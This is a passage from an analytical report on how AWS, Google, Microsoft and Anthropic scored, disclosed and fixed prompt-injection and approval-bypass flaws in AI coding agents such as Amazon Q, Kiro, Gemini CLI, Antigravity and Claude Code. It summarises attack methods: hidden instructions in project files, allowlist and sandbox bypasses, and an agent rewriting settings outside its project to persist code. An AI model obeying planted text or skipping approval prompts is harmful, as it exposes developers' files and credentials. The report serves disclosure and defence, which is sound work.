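FIRST's definition of user interaction distinguishes flaws an attacker can exploit at will from those where "a separate user (or user-initiated process) must participate in some manner". Microsoft was right to choose "Required", because Rehberger's attack did nothing until a developer opened the project and asked the agent about it. But the definition covers any participation, whether or not the developer knew what would happen, agreed to it or was careless. A vendor therefore can't treat "Required" as a finding that the user is responsible.

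There is a reasonable case for "None" when the agent works unattended. If it runs on a build server and reads each bug report as it comes in, a stranger could start the attack by filing a report, without any developer doing anything. When an attack needs a particular configuration, FIRST tells analysts to score the flaw as if the product were set up that way. That would favour the higher score if the flaw also exists in the unattended version, but Rehberger demonstrated his attacks in editors with a person at the keyboard.

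The definition of "Local" reproduced in the *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator* includes an attacker elsewhere who tricks "a legitimate user into opening a malicious document", so the attacker doesn't need prior access to the machine. A hostile project folder fits that description quite well. Rehberger points out that planted text can also reach the agent through a web page or a GitHub issue, which is an argument for "Network". But FIRST reserves "Network" for software that is itself exposed to the network, and an editor that fetches a page is at best a borderline case.

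These two judgements depend on each other. Planted text counts as a local attack because a person opens something. Without that step, the definition of "Local" covers only an attacker who sits at the keyboard or logs in remotely, which doesn't describe someone who hides a sentence in a bug report. The 8.4 in the table is therefore calculated correctly but hard to defend as a score for prompt injection. An analyst who decides that no user takes part should probably also choose "Network", which raises the score to 9.8.

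None of this, including a requirement for user interaction, could have kept the Amazon Q flaw below AWS's CVE threshold of 4.0. If the attacker gains full control of the developer's files and programs, the impact part of the severity score alone is 5.873. Even with every other input at its lowest-scoring value (an attacker with physical access and administrator rights, a difficult attack and a user who must take part), the total is 6.0.

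If AWS's phrase about system compromise were literally true, the flaw would score zero. FIRST tells analysts to count only the access an attacker gains through the flaw, and someone who already controls the computer gains nothing, so all three impact values would be zero. Whether the flaw scores 7.8 or zero therefore depends on whether planting a comment in a source file counts as compromising the system. It clearly doesn't in Rehberger's scenario, where the attacker publishes a project and waits for a developer to download it. Microsoft made the same judgement about Copilot when it chose "None" for the privileges an attacker needs.

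### The bulletin of October 7

AWS addressed the subject again on October 7, 2025, when it responded to Rehberger's blog posts by title in bulletin AWS-2025-019, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). By then, three releases had added approval prompts. Two were versions of the Language Server, the component that runs Amazon Q inside code editors.

| Release | Date, according to AWS | What now needs approval | Days until the bulletin |
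| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language Server 1.22.0 | July 17 | Certain commands for searching files and printing text | 82 |
| Language Server 1.24.0 | July 29 | Network lookup commands that could leak data | 70 |
| Kiro 0.1.42 | August 1 | Actions through settings files that could run code, in Supervised mode | 67 |

For those 67 to 82 days, customers had to rely on Rehberger's blog, Embrace the Red, to learn why they should upgrade. The blog reported at the time that AWS had told Rehberger it would publish neither an advisory nor a CVE for the invisible instructions. AWS did later cover that report in the bulletin, which it marked "Important (requires attention)", but the bulletin lists no CVE identifier for any of the flaws. It thanks Rehberger's blog, the security company HiddenLayer and Marzuk for their help.

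A bulletin without a CVE is still much better than a silent fix, but this one could confuse a careful reader. AWS mistakenly lists Kiro 0.1.42 as the affected version, a few lines after saying that 0.1.42 contains the fix.

The bulletin and Rehberger's account also differ on the invisible instructions. He had advised AWS to strip the hidden characters or add other safeguards, such as a human check, and AWS told him on August 8 that it had resolved the issue. In the bulletin, AWS gives July 17 as the fix date and describes only the new approval prompts. These would stop the harmful command from running without approval, but the agent could still read the hidden text.

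### Is running malicious content the user's own act?

In the bulletin, AWS stated a condition for exploiting each flaw. The Amazon Q commands required an open chat session and "intentional access to a malicious file". The data leak required a developer to accept a suggestion that came from planted text. The Kiro flaw required "local system access to inject instructions". AWS then referred customers to its shared responsibility models and recommended that they use suitable security controls.

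Together, these conditions amount to an argument that the harm follows from the developer's own choice to bring in the malicious content and act on it. The argument has some merit. If a person downloads a hostile program and runs it, nobody assigns the operating system a CVE for running it. A coding agent is meant to run commands, and its vendor can't inspect every project its customers open.

The argument depends on what the developer agreed to, however. In the Amazon Q demonstration, the developer asked for an explanation of a file that turned out to be malicious. The developer accessed the file intentionally, but asking what code does is not the same as agreeing to run it. Developers often read unfamiliar code to find out whether it is safe. Rehberger makes a similar point about Kiro, where the victim only had to chat about the hostile code, without compiling or running it.

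AWS's position is stronger when a developer sees a command and accepts it. AWS describes the data leak roughly this way, but in the same sentence it says the commands could send data out "without HITL confirmation" (HITL, or "human in the loop", is AWS's term for the approval step). If the developer was not asked to confirm the command, it isn't clear what they accepted.

Rehberger lists several ways for planted text to reach Kiro without local access, including uploaded files and data that other tools return. AWS may have been using "local" in the broad CVSS sense, which includes attacks by a remote attacker who gets the victim to open a file. In that case, the local access condition would be a weak reason not to issue a CVE, since Microsoft scored the Copilot flaw as local and still issued one.

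The product's own rules also count against AWS. Amazon Q asked for approval before running commands, except those that only read. A developer who relied on this would have expected to be asked before the agent started another program. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes the violation of an implicit security policy, and a list of commands that may skip approval is at least an implicit policy. If AWS answered that the agent followed this policy because the command was on the list, then no mistake in such a list could ever be a vulnerability. AWS's CVE policy allows refusal when a developer causes the problem by loosening a setting, but here the mistake was in a list that AWS had written.

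AWS's fix for Kiro sensibly treats the agent's two modes differently. The flaw let Kiro skip approval in both Autopilot and Supervised mode. The affected actions now need approval in Supervised mode but not in Autopilot, which users choose so that the agent can work on its own. But this distinction makes sense only if Supervised mode was supposed to guarantee that a person would be asked, and before August 1 Kiro could take those actions in that mode without asking.

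The new prompts look more like the correction of an error than a precaution against something that was the user's responsibility. As far as Rehberger could tell from the code changes, AWS moved the command from the read-only category to the one for commands that change things. If asking about the file had already amounted to approval, the new prompt would have been redundant. Still, a vendor may add a prompt as a precaution without admitting to a vulnerability, and it would be bad to treat every such improvement as an admission.

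AWS assigned no CVE for the prompt that worked reliably, but it did assign one to another Amazon Q problem in the same month. An intruder had used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to the VS Code extension, and AWS released a version containing it (AWS bulletin on CVE-2025-8217, 2025). The code included a prompt telling Amazon Q to delete local files and cloud resources, but a formatting error kept it from working, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

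There is some logic to this, because the intruder had tampered with AWS's own product and customers had only installed it. AWS seems to have based its decision more on who let the malicious text in than on what the text could do. That is a workable way to assign blame but a poor way to decide what customers need to know, since anyone using an old version of Amazon Q was exposed to Rehberger's attack regardless of who was at fault.

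Another defence of the refusal is that prompt injection is a property of language models, not a defect in one version of a program. Breached.company, a security news site, considers this view coherent and warns that giving every such attack path a CVE would produce a flood of them. The objection would be fair if the CVE were for "the model followed planted text", but it applies much less well to a missing approval prompt. AWS could name the release in which each approval prompt first appeared, so the defect did belong to particular versions.

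### What AWS did in 2026

On June 23, 2026, AWS issued CVE-2026-12957 for a flaw in Amazon Q that also let a hostile project run commands. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that a settings file in a project could start programs on the developer's computer, with access to the developer's cloud credentials. According to Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution*, they reported the flaw on April 20, and AWS fixed it on May 12, six weeks before it issued the CVE. The bulletin AWS published with the CVE also covered a second flaw, CVE-2026-12958.

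AWS's 2026 flaw and Microsoft's 2025 Copilot flaw are equally severe under CVSS 3.1, with both scoring 7.8. NVD's *CVE-2026-12957 Detail* (2026) also lists a score of 8.5 for the AWS flaw, which it attributes to Amazon, but that score uses the newer CVSS 4.0 and isn't comparable with Copilot's 7.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12957* (2026), a page from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives both of the AWS flaw's scores. The version 3.1 vector in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-12957* also matches Microsoft's judgements for Copilot.

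AWS and Wiz disagree about what the user had to do. AWS's bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), states that the attack "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted". Wiz says that opening the folder and activating Amazon Q was enough, and that no workspace trust check stopped the programs from starting in an untrusted folder. The Hacker News (2026) narrows the difference by describing Wiz's complaint as the lack of a separate approval step for the programs.

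Even by AWS's account, a developer who trusted a folder had not agreed to start a program chosen by the folder's author. AWS evidently saw the problem, because Amazon Q now displays a warning and lets the developer reject the program before it runs. AWS also rated the user's involvement as "passive" rather than "active" under CVSS 4.0. That rating seems slightly inconsistent with the bulletin, in which the user has to answer a trust prompt.

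The flaw was of a different kind, so this case doesn't show that AWS had changed its criteria. Amazon Q read the settings file and started the program without the language model deciding anything, so the attack didn't depend on how the model responded. This is a familiar type of software defect, and AWS had already treated a similar one as a vulnerability in January. AWS's *CVE-2026-0830* (2026) covers a flaw in Kiro in which specially crafted folder names could cause commands to run when a user opened a project.

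But the June decision weakens one part of the 2025 argument. AWS wrote that the user had to trust the project, but still assigned a CVE. If trusting a malicious folder doesn't rule out a vulnerability, asking about a malicious file shouldn't either.

Stronger evidence of a change came on August 3, 2026, when AWS assigned CVE-2026-18733 to a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, an open-source package for building AI agents. The package asks a person to approve commands, but the language model could control a setting that turned off the approval prompt. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), text planted in material the agent reads could therefore cause commands to run "without operator approval". Rehberger had reported a very similar problem in Kiro a year earlier. On the same day, AWS issued *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) for a flaw in a tool that connects AI assistants to its message service. An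 attacker could use prompt injection to obtain login credentials through that flaw.

AWS hasn't assigned a CVE to every such flaw in its products. Gridinsoft's *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution* describes a later flaw in Kiro, which AWS fixed in version 0.11.130 without a CVE. The attack also relied on planted text, and it didn't always work because the model's behaviour varied. Breached.company also reports a 2026 Kiro flaw with no CVE and says AWS had declined to assign one for related findings.

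One possible explanation for these decisions is that AWS readily assigns CVEs to conventional defects in its coding agents but is reluctant when the attack has to go through the model. By August 2026, it had dropped that reluctance for some of its open-source packages, but apparently not for Kiro. Another possible explanation is that AWS's policy treats the need for customers to act as one of the grounds for a CVE. Developers who build packages such as Strands Agents Tools into their own software have to upgrade them themselves, whereas AWS can deliver a new version of Kiro to its users. This explanation fits less well, because the language server in Amazon Q normally updates itself too, and AWS still gave its June flaw a CVE.

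## Gemini CLI and Antigravity: how Google changed its ratings

In the summer of 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, let dangerous commands through on the basis of harmless ones, as Amazon Q did. Google released the tool on June 25, and the security company Tracebit reported the fault two days later. Google first gave the report its lowest severity level. Almost four weeks later it raised the report to the second-highest level, and it shipped a fix within two days. Google also closed a report about Antigravity, its code editor, as intended behaviour, then reopened it the same day.

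### Gemini CLI, 2025: from S4 to S1

Gemini CLI asked before it ran a shell command, but the user could allow a particular command for the rest of the session. Tracebit showed that planted text could get a harmful command past this allowlist and keep it off the screen. For the attack to work, the user only had to ask Gemini CLI about an unfamiliar project and allow one harmless search command.

| Date in 2025 | Event, according to Tracebit | Days since the report |
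| --- | --- | --- |
| June 27 | Tracebit reports the flaw; Google rates it P2/S4 | 0 |
| July 23 | Google changes the rating to P1/S1 and escalates the report to the product team | 26 |
| July 25 | Google releases the fix in version 0.1.14 | 28 |
| July 28 | Agreed date for publication | 31 |

The letters refer to two scales that run from 0, the most serious, to 4. P is priority, or how soon staff should deal with an issue, and S is severity, or how much harm it can do. In its issue-tracker guide, Google describes P0 as a problem that needs immediate work with as many resources as it takes. P1 needs a quick response, P2 needs one "on a reasonable timescale", and P3 and P4 can wait until staff are able to get to them. Google adds that its teams generally apply their own criteria.

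P2 is also the default priority, so Google's staff may have left it unchanged. S4 looks more like a judgement, because it is the lowest severity level. A jump of three severity levels is large for a flaw that hadn't changed, and Tracebit mentions neither new evidence nor an explanation from Google. One plausible explanation is that Google rushed its first rating, which it gave on the day of the report, when the product was two days old. Another is that other people's reports of the same weakness made it harder to dismiss.

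The low severity rating seems to have delayed Google's fix more than the engineering did. Google took 28 days, compared with 13 for AWS to fix Amazon Q and 44 for Microsoft to fix Copilot. For the first 26 days, Google rated the report at the lowest severity. Its engineers then needed only two days, unless they had already started work because of someone else's report.

### A sandbox that was off by default

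Google read a draft of Tracebit's post and sent a comment on July 25, the day of the fix. It said its security model for Gemini CLI was "centered on providing robust, multi-layered sandboxing". A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach. Google said Gemini CLI works with three common sandboxing tools. Users who choose not to use a sandbox see a warning in red text throughout the session.

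Tracebit agreed that it had run its demonstration without a sandbox and that the red warning was on the screen, but said that "no sandbox" is the program's default setting. SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* reports both statements.

Google was right that a sandbox can limit the damage from a bad command, but that is a weak reason for a low rating, and it isn't clear that Google's staff used it as one in June. Google described users as choosing to go without a sandbox, when most of them had probably made no choice. CISA advises vendors against relying on customers to harden a product, and Google had left the sandbox off by default.

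The red warning also makes the approval step more important. A developer who knows that commands run without isolation has good reason to read each approval prompt carefully, but Tracebit's attack kept the second prompt from appearing. Google fixed this, and Tracebit says that in the fixed version the harmful command is clearly visible and the user has to approve the additional programs it calls.

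Tracebit also examined OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, and neither appeared vulnerable. Both checked commands more strictly, and their models seemed to resist the planted text better. Their stricter checks suggest that the flaw was not an unavoidable result of prompt injection, which affects all three tools.

### No CVE for the 2025 flaw

Google doesn't appear to have assigned a CVE to the flaw. Tracebit mentions none. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Google/Gemini-Cli package*, a list of known flaws in the package that installs Gemini CLI, contained only one entry in May 2026, for a different flaw that Google disclosed that April.

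The user had allowed a search, but Gemini CLI ran something else under that permission because Google's code compared the two incorrectly. That weakens the case for not assigning a CVE under the CVE Program's exclusion for settings that users change themselves, even though the attack worked only after the user had added a command to the allowlist. Google also knew that the flaw would become public within days, which counts in favour of a CVE under the same rules.

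Tracebit says several people independently found at least the faulty command check in the month before the fix, and it links to three of them. Google published no advisory, so users of older versions could learn that they needed to upgrade only from Tracebit's blog and the press. That makes this a silent fix, although Google had agreed a publication date with Tracebit.

Other reports about Gemini CLI followed that year. A report about a parsing flaw, from a researcher who publishes as xplo1t-sec, went back to Google's reward panel for reconsideration on September 10, and Google accepted it and paid a bounty on October 7. *From Prompt to Exploit* (Tokarev, 2025) describes two more flaws that let an attacker run commands. The security company Cyera had reported both, and Google had fixed them through its reward programme. The GitLab list has no entry for any of these flaws either.

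### Gemini CLI, 2026: a score of 10.0

Google handled the next serious case very differently. On April 24, 2026, it published a security advisory, GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g, for Gemini CLI and the companion tool that runs it in GitHub's automation service. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the advisory had a severity score of 10.0, the maximum, and no CVE. The advisory's number comes from GitHub's own system, which projects can use without a CVE.

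Google covered two flaws in one advisory, which Corgea's *Gemini CLI* reproduces. Both affected headless mode, in which the program runs with no user present to answer questions.

| | Folder trust | Command allowlist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finder credited by Google in the advisory | Elad Meged, Novee Security | Dan Lisichkin, Pillar Security |
| What went wrong | In headless mode, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder and loaded its settings | In the mode that approves every action, Gemini CLI ignored limits on which commands the agent could run |
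| Needs prompt injection? | No | Yes |
| Described in the later CVE record? | Yes | No |

*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) includes a timeline of Lisichkin's half. He reported the problem on April 16, and Google acknowledged it that day. On April 17, Google disabled the vulnerable automated jobs in several of its own projects. On April 20, Lisichkin showed that an outsider could have gained control of Gemini CLI's own source code. The advisory followed on April 24, eight days after the first report. Lisichkin writes in his summary that Google patched the problem within two days, but he is probably referring to the disabled jobs, because his timeline shows that the new version was published on April 24.

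Google's advisory used mild language for a flaw with the maximum score, calling the old behaviour "potentially risky" and describing the changes as hardening. But the changes were drastic. Gemini CLI now requires explicit trust in a folder even when it runs unattended, and Google warned that automated jobs that relied on the old behaviour would stop loading their settings until their owners reviewed them.

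The score follows from the same formula that gave Microsoft's Copilot flaw 7.8. GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) lists the judgements behind it under CVSS 3.1. Three of them differ from Microsoft's: the attack comes over the network, no user has to take part, and the harm crosses into another system (a changed scope). The first two would have raised Copilot's score to 9.8. A changed scope brings in a different equation for the impact and multiplies the total by 1.08:

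Impact = 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Score = 1.08 × (6.048 + 3.887) = 10.73, which CVSS caps at 10.0

All three judgements fit an unattended agent well. If a public project uses Gemini CLI to review changes from strangers, a stranger can submit a change containing a hostile settings file. The review job starts automatically and Gemini CLI loads the file, without anyone opening a folder or asking a question. The changed scope also makes sense, because Novee found that the attacker's commands ran on the host machine before the agent's sandbox had started. Google's 2025 argument about sandboxing would therefore not have applied.

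Kovacs reports in *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* that the attack Novee found "did not involve any prompt injection or model decision". This supports rating the attack as easy to carry out, since its success doesn't depend on how a model responds. But it explains little of the gap between 10.0 and 7.8. If an analyst rated the attack as hard because a model had to cooperate, and changed nothing else, the score would still be 9.0. The absence of a person affects the score more, because the attack then requires no user interaction and can hardly count as local.

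The remark may have mattered more for how Google classified the flaw. If the model plays no part in the attack, a vendor can't respond that models sometimes follow planted text. The program is loading a stranger's settings without the user's approval, which any security team would recognise as a defect.

Lisichkin instead attributes the critical rating to the bypass he found, which does rely on prompt injection. He could be right about the April score, since the advisory has one score for both flaws. But the CVE record describes only the folder-trust flaw and still has a score of 10.0, so that flaw is enough on its own for the maximum score.

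### A late CVE and a second score

Google published CVE-2026-12537 on June 24, 2026, 61 days after the advisory. The official record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), shows that Google's cloud division assigned the number and had reserved it only a week earlier. The record credits Meged and another researcher, Devansh Batham, but not Lisichkin.

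Because of the delay, companies whose scanners relied on the US National Vulnerability Database had to wait until June for a warning. Companies that checked their software against GitLab's advisory database, which lists the flaw under April 24, could have learned of it without a CVE. The omission of the allowlist flaw probably made less difference, because version 0.39.1 fixed both flaws and a warning about one would lead to the same upgrade. But it leaves the allowlist flaw, which involves prompt injection, without its own description in the CVE record.

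A security team that looked up the CVE could also have found two different scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) gives 10.0 under CVSS 4.0 and 7.8 under version 3, although GitLab had listed the same advisory at 10.0 under version 3.1. Action1's *CVE-2026-12537*, a page from a company that sells patching software, lists the attack vector as local next to the 7.8. As with Copilot, a local attack that needs no action from a user would score 8.4, so whoever gave this flaw 7.8 probably also assumed that a user had to take part.

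That description fits this flaw poorly, because Google says the flaw is limited to headless use. It would suit a developer who opens a hostile project in an editor. The 10.0 score is more accurate, and a company that sets its patching deadlines by the lower score would treat an urgent fix as a routine upgrade.

CVSS 4.0 has an optional field in which vendors state how urgent they consider a flaw. In its own entry in the record, Google chose "Clear", which means no urgency. This too is a little odd, but Google may have reasoned that the fix had been out for two months and that its GitHub tool installs the latest version by default. In the same record, CISA noted no known exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control.

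The April fix also left a gap. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that Gemini CLI then enforced command limits only if the user had written them under a newer setting name. Some of Google's own automated jobs still used the old name, so the agent in those jobs could again run any command. Lisichkin reported this on June 11, and Google made the first fixes on June 17 and confirmed the repair on August 14. A search of Google's own projects in April might have caught the problem.

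### Antigravity's list of known issues

Google released Antigravity on November 18, 2025, and reports of flaws followed immediately. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that Antigravity was developed from Windsurf, an AI code editor whose code Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. He had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and found them again in Antigravity.

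After researchers began sending reports, Google published a page of known issues for Antigravity and said its team was working on fixes. Rehberger guesses that the product's release caught Google's security team somewhat off guard. The page had two entries, one for planted text that makes the agent leak data and one for planted text that makes it run commands. Google would not pay a bounty for reports of either.

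The second entry had an exception, and it depended on a setting for terminal commands:

| Setting | Who decides whether a command runs | Treatment under the known-issues page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | The user, except for commands on an allowlist | Google asks researchers to file a report |
| Auto (the default) | The agent | Known issue |
| Turbo | Nobody; every command runs unless a blocklist names it | Known issue |

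Vendors more often exclude flaws that appear only after a user has changed a setting. Google excluded flaws that appeared under the default setting, Auto, and asked for reports of those that appeared after a user had turned automatic execution off. A reasonable argument for this is that a user on Auto has left the decision to a model, and its occasional bad decisions are a known weakness. Google promises users who turn automatic execution off that it will ask before each command, and a command that runs anyway breaks that promise.

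The argument is less reassuring for customers, most of whom probably kept the default. Google put the list under invalid reports on its website for bug hunters, where researchers would see it but few developers would look. Developers saw a narrower warning when they opened a new project. According to Mindgard, it covered unsafe actions the agent might take that could leak or destroy data, but not the possibility that a stranger's code might run.

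### Mindgard's report, November 2025

Mindgard reported a flaw in Antigravity the day after its release. A hostile project could get the agent to change one of Antigravity's settings files so that an attacker's program ran every time the editor started, even after the user had removed and reinstalled Antigravity. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) says this worked with automatic execution off, with the agent barred from files outside the project, and with the strictest review settings on.

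| Date in 2025 | Event, according to Mindgard |
| --- | --- |
| November 19 | Mindgard reports the flaw |
| November 20 | Google says it has triaged the report and is investigating |
| November 21 | Google closes the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)"; Mindgard objects and Google reopens it |
| November 25 | Google widens the known-issues page; Mindgard publishes; Google passes the report to the product team and says it seems not severe enough for a reward |

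Google's two reasons for closing the report are hard to reconcile. The intended-behaviour label means that the product behaved as expected, but Google's accompanying message said it rejected the report because "we already know about this issue" and linked to the known-issues page. Google's issue tracker has a separate status for duplicates, so Google doesn't need to label a known flaw as intended behaviour.

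The page didn't describe Mindgard's flaw either. Mindgard had turned off automatic execution, which was the condition under which Google asked for reports. The agent also changed the file with its editing tool rather than the tool that runs terminal commands. Google reopened the report the day Mindgard pointed out the mismatch, which suggests that someone had matched the report to the new list without checking the details.

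On November 25, Google broadened the entry on leaked data. The entry had mentioned only one route for a leak, but now covered "multiple vectors", including the agent's use of tools, and leaks "by other means". Mindgard objected that Google had not told it about the change, and criticised vendors that quietly redefine known issues after receiving a report.

Mindgard's complaint about transparency is fair, because researchers can't judge what is in scope if the list changes without notice. But the new wording doesn't seem aimed at Mindgard, since it concerns leaked data and Mindgard had reported a way to run programs. Mindgard said the wider wording still didn't cover its flaw. The change fits one of Rehberger's findings much better, in which the agent used its tool for reading web pages to send a file's contents to an attacker.

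Mindgard's timing is also open to criticism. It published the attack in detail six days after the report and four days after Google reopened it, although the usual disclosure deadline is 90 days. It also described the flaw as deliberately unmitigated while Google was reviewing the report again. In its defence, Mindgard had found no setting that protected users, and it wanted to warn them. Google sent its next messages later the same day. The publication may have made Google reply sooner, though Google may have been about to write anyway.

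In those messages Google asked about one more setting, and Mindgard replied that the attack worked regardless of it. Google then said the product team would decide whether a fix was required. It initially considered the issue "not severe enough to qualify for a reward", but said its reward panel would review it more closely at the next meeting. Google gave no reason for its initial view, which is surprising because the flaw persisted after a reinstallation and under every protective setting Mindgard had tried.

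The final outcome is unknown. Mindgard's post, last updated on December 8, 2025, does not record a decision by the panel. Its separate disclosure record, *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025), gives the dates of discovery, report and publication but no fix, payment or CVE.

### Pillar's report, January 2026

Seven weeks after Mindgard's report, Lisichkin reported to Google another way to run programs through Antigravity. The editor's file-search tool accepted text that turned a search into a command, and Antigravity's command restrictions didn't apply because it didn't treat searches as commands. Lisichkin (2026) says in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* that he confirmed the attack with automatic execution off and Secure Mode on. Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting, is supposed to confine every command to a sandbox.

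This time Google accepted the report, fixed the flaw and paid.

| | Mindgard | Pillar Security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported | November 19, 2025 | January 7, 2026 |
| First decision | Closed after two days, then reopened | Accepted after 17 days |
| Automatic execution during the test | Off | Off |
| Fixed | No date published | February 28, 2026 (52 days) |
| Payment | First judged not severe enough; no final decision published | Bounty on March 26, 2026; amount not published |
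| Finder's publication | November 25, 2025 | April 20, 2026 |

The January date comes from Lisichkin's timeline. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* gives January 6, which would make the time to the fix 53 days. Lisichkin mentions no CVE for the flaw, although in the same post he gives the CVE number for a flaw he had found in Cursor.

The setting on the known-issues page can't explain the different treatment, because both attacks worked with automatic execution off. The strength of the demonstrations can't explain it either. In Lisichkin's first report, he gave the agent the instructions directly, though his post describes text planted in a source file as another way to get the same result. In Mindgard's first report, a hostile project already took over the editor as soon as the user typed any message.

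The type of flaw better explains why Google treated the two reports differently. Lisichkin had found a tool that didn't check its input, which is one of the oldest kinds of software defect, and Google could fix it without changing what the agent was allowed to do. Mindgard's attack relied on the fact that Antigravity is supposed to follow rules written by a project's author, so Google's staff could easily see the result as the product working as designed. The agent had also ignored the ban on changing files outside the project, which makes "intended behaviour" hard to defend, but noticing this takes a careful reading of the report.

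Trust in the project probably mattered too. Mindgard's hostile rules sat in a folder that the user had declared safe, and Google later rejected another report about Antigravity, citing folder trust. Mindgard answered that the agent doesn't work at all in an untrusted folder, so users have to trust the folder to use the product. Lisichkin's victims presumably had to do the same, but Google didn't hold that against him. He could point to Secure Mode, which Google had promised would protect users even inside a trusted project.

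Timing may explain some of the difference. Google received Mindgard's report one day after the release, along with many others, and closed it in two days with a standard message. It took 17 days to accept Lisichkin's. The reward process also suited researchers who waited. Google's panel paid Lisichkin almost four weeks after the fix, whereas Mindgard published before the panel met. Google's first assessment of Mindgard's flaw was therefore provisional. The panel had already reversed an earlier assessment when it paid xplo1t-sec for the Gemini CLI report it had been asked to reconsider. But in July 2026, Google downgraded several other reports.

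## Claude Code and Cursor: command-check bypasses the vendors accepted

At least 22 CVEs for Claude Code became public between August 2025 and May 2026. CVELogic, a vulnerability tracker, lists 20 from September onwards, and two more were published in August. In most of them, Claude Code ran a command or changed a file without the promised approval prompt, or acted on a project's settings before the user had trusted the folder. Cursor has CVEs for similar flaws in its allowlist. Both companies have also rejected reports that look similar, so the accepted reports are the best guide to what each company regards as a vulnerability.

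### Commands that ran without a prompt

The earliest of these CVEs, CVE-2025-54795, is typical. Claude Code misread a command and ran it without asking for approval. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported the flaw. On August 4, Anthropic published the advisory, which is reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025). Anthropic wrote that a reliable attack "requires the ability to add untrusted content into a Claude Code context window", the text the model is working from. This is prompt injection, and Anthropic used the same sentence for every flaw in the table.

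| CVE | Reporter | Fixed in version | Advisory published | Score (CVSS 4.0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-54795 | Elad Beber, Cymulate | 1.0.20 | August 4, 2025 | 8.7 |
| CVE-2025-55284 | HackerOne user wunderwuzzi23 | 1.0.24 or earlier | August 18, 2025 | 7.1 |
| CVE-2025-58764 | NVIDIA AI Red Team | 1.0.105 | September 10, 2025 | 8.7 |
| CVE-2025-66032 | RyotaK, GMO Flatt Security | 1.0.93 | December 3, 2025 | 8.7 |

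Anthropic therefore counts a bypass as a vulnerability when the attack starts with planted text. It stated the same condition in several advisories of February 2026. In a later one, about a sandbox escape, it referred explicitly to a malicious project "containing prompt injection content", as GitLab records. The four advisories in the table give no report dates, so readers can't tell from them how long the fixes took. They don't mention bounties either, and Anthropic promised none in its public programme at the time.

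CVE-2025-55284 closely resembles the Amazon Q flaw that AWS fixed in July 2025 without a CVE. In both products, the vendor's list of safe commands was too broad. Anthropic issued a CVE even though customers had nothing left to do. According to the advisory in GitLab (2025), it had already forced users of the affected versions to update. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that the score was lower, at 7.1, because the attacker could read data but not change it.

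There were more bypasses than CVEs. CVE-2025-66032 alone covers eight, all found by RyotaK, according to a GMO Flatt Security post of January 12, 2026, collected by Intruder. The advisory for that CVE came at least 84 days after Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.93, since version 1.0.105 was already out on September 10. The delay probably did little harm, because an earlier advisory in September had already given anyone on such an old version a reason to upgrade.

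Anthropic's CVSS 4.0 scores for misread commands fell by a point over the winter. Beber's flaw scores 8.7 in OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025), and CVE-2026-24887, published in February 2026, scores 7.7 in OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026). The two vectors differ only in whether the attack depends on special conditions in the victim's system, a field that changed from "none" to "present" although Anthropic described both attacks in nearly the same words. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) list two of the 2025 flaws at 9.8 under the older version 3. That score assumes no user takes part, whereas the CVSS 4.0 vectors treat the user as a passive participant.

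A flaw that works only under loose settings can still get a CVE. CVE-2026-25723, which scored 7.7, worked only in Claude Code's looser editing mode, where users are responsible under Anthropic's bounty policy for what changed files do. But the flaw also let the agent write outside the project folder, and Anthropic promises that Claude Code will still ask about paths outside that folder.

Anthropic has even issued CVEs for flaws with very low scores. In two cases, Claude Code could get around a rule barring it from a file by reaching the file through a link. OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025) gives the first flaw a score of 2.3, and the second, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), has the same score. AWS would not have assigned a CVE to either flaw, because it requires a score of at least 4.0. The 2.3 score looks too low, since it is based on a limited loss of confidentiality, and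 people tend to write such rules for the files they most want to keep secret.

Rules that block commands are weaker. Chen and Lin (*CmdNeedle*, 2026) found that some commands can get past even a well-maintained denylist built into Claude Code. Anthropic's documentation warns that a blocking rule matches a command "as written" and recommends the sandbox for network limits that don't depend on the command's wording. If a researcher gets past such a rule by rephrasing a command, Anthropic may therefore reply that the behaviour is documented. The last CVE for a misread command on CVELogic's list dates from February 6, 2026, three months before Anthropic's new bounty policy made such reports likely to count as duplicates.

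### Code that ran before the user trusted the folder

Researchers at the security company Check Point reported three flaws in how Claude Code handled a project's settings. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) gives full dates for each, so these are the easiest Claude Code cases to time.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Days to fix | Published | Identifier and score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
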